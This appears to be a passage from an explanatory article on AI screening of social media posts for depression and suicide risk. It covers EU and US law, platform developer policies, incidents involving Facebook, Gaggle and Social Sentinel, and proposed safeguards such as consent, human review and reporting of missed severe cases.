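Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned most uses of emotion recognition in schools and workplaces. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and the European Commission's guidelines confirm that analysing written text doesn't count. A school would therefore usually break the ban if it used AI to infer sadness from students' faces, but not if it scanned their essays, although the GDPR would still apply.

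Whether a classifier is a medical device depends mainly on its intended purpose. In the EU, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing, predicting or monitoring disease. American law uses a similar test but exempts software that supports health professionals, provided they can review the basis for a recommendation themselves instead of relying on it. A program that outputs only "severe" probably wouldn't meet that condition, and the exemption doesn't cover software that gives results directly to patients.

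This gives companies a reason to be careful how they describe their algorithms. In 2021 Facebook added a note to Card's article saying that its algorithms "are not intended to diagnose or treat" any condition. Mason Marks, a health law scholar, argued in 2018 that scoring people's suicide risk and calling the police amounts to practising medicine, and that regulators should require evidence that it is safe and effective. Facebook disputed that its programme was health screening. The woman in Ohio had to have a psychiatric evaluation whether or not the programme counted as health screening.

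Platforms' own rules can be stricter than the law. The developer policy of X, formerly Twitter, bars developers from inferring a user's health from their posts but allows aggregate analysis that stores no personal data, so a researcher could estimate how common depressive language is in a city, but a company couldn't sell a list of depressed users. The policy applies to outside developers and doesn't stop a platform from analysing its own users, as Facebook does.

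### Which safeguards would help?

Getting consent from the people being screened would prevent the worst surprises. Radar asked for consent from the followers, but not from the people they were monitoring. A better design would let people choose to have their own posts screened and decide who sees the result. This would reach fewer people, and would probably miss those who least suspect that they are depressed. But people who agree to screening are more likely to answer follow-up questions, and a flag is of little use without those answers.

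Human review is good at removing obvious mistakes, such as the flag on the fishing tournament. It is much less useful for ambiguous posts, because the reviewer sees the same text as the software and can't tell how long someone has felt low or whether they are joking. Reviewers also need time and training. The Lawrence Journal-World's *New security system that monitors students' computer use has 'inundated' district* reports that alerts overwhelmed staff when Lawrence introduced Gaggle in 2023, and that the superintendent apologised and blamed a lack of training. Review is more useful if the reviewer asks the person about the post before anyone else contacts them.

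If a tool could answer "insufficient evidence", it could avoid wrongly telling people who post little that they show no signs of depression, and a service could offer them a questionnaire instead. Developers would need to report how often the tool gives this answer and count depressed people who receive it as missed cases. Otherwise a tool could look very accurate by answering only the easy cases.

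Reporting missed severe cases is probably the most neglected safeguard. The Social Sentinel investigation could examine only the posts that the software had flagged, and Facebook's totals also leave out missed cases. To find these cases, researchers must interview unflagged users too, and they need enough severe cases to estimate the miss rate precisely. If a tool finds 40 of 50 severely depressed people, its sensitivity for severe depression is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so it might miss anywhere from one severe case in nine to one in three.

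Testing before release would have exposed many of these problems. A developer can run a classifier on volunteers' posts without sending any alerts and compare its results with diagnostic interviews. If it does well enough, a randomised trial could compare people whose flags lead to an offer of care with people whose flags don't. Customers have rarely had this kind of evidence. When a police lieutenant at the University of Texas at Dallas asked for data on whether Social Sentinel had prevented any harm, his chief forwarded the question to the company, and the employee who received it didn't answer.
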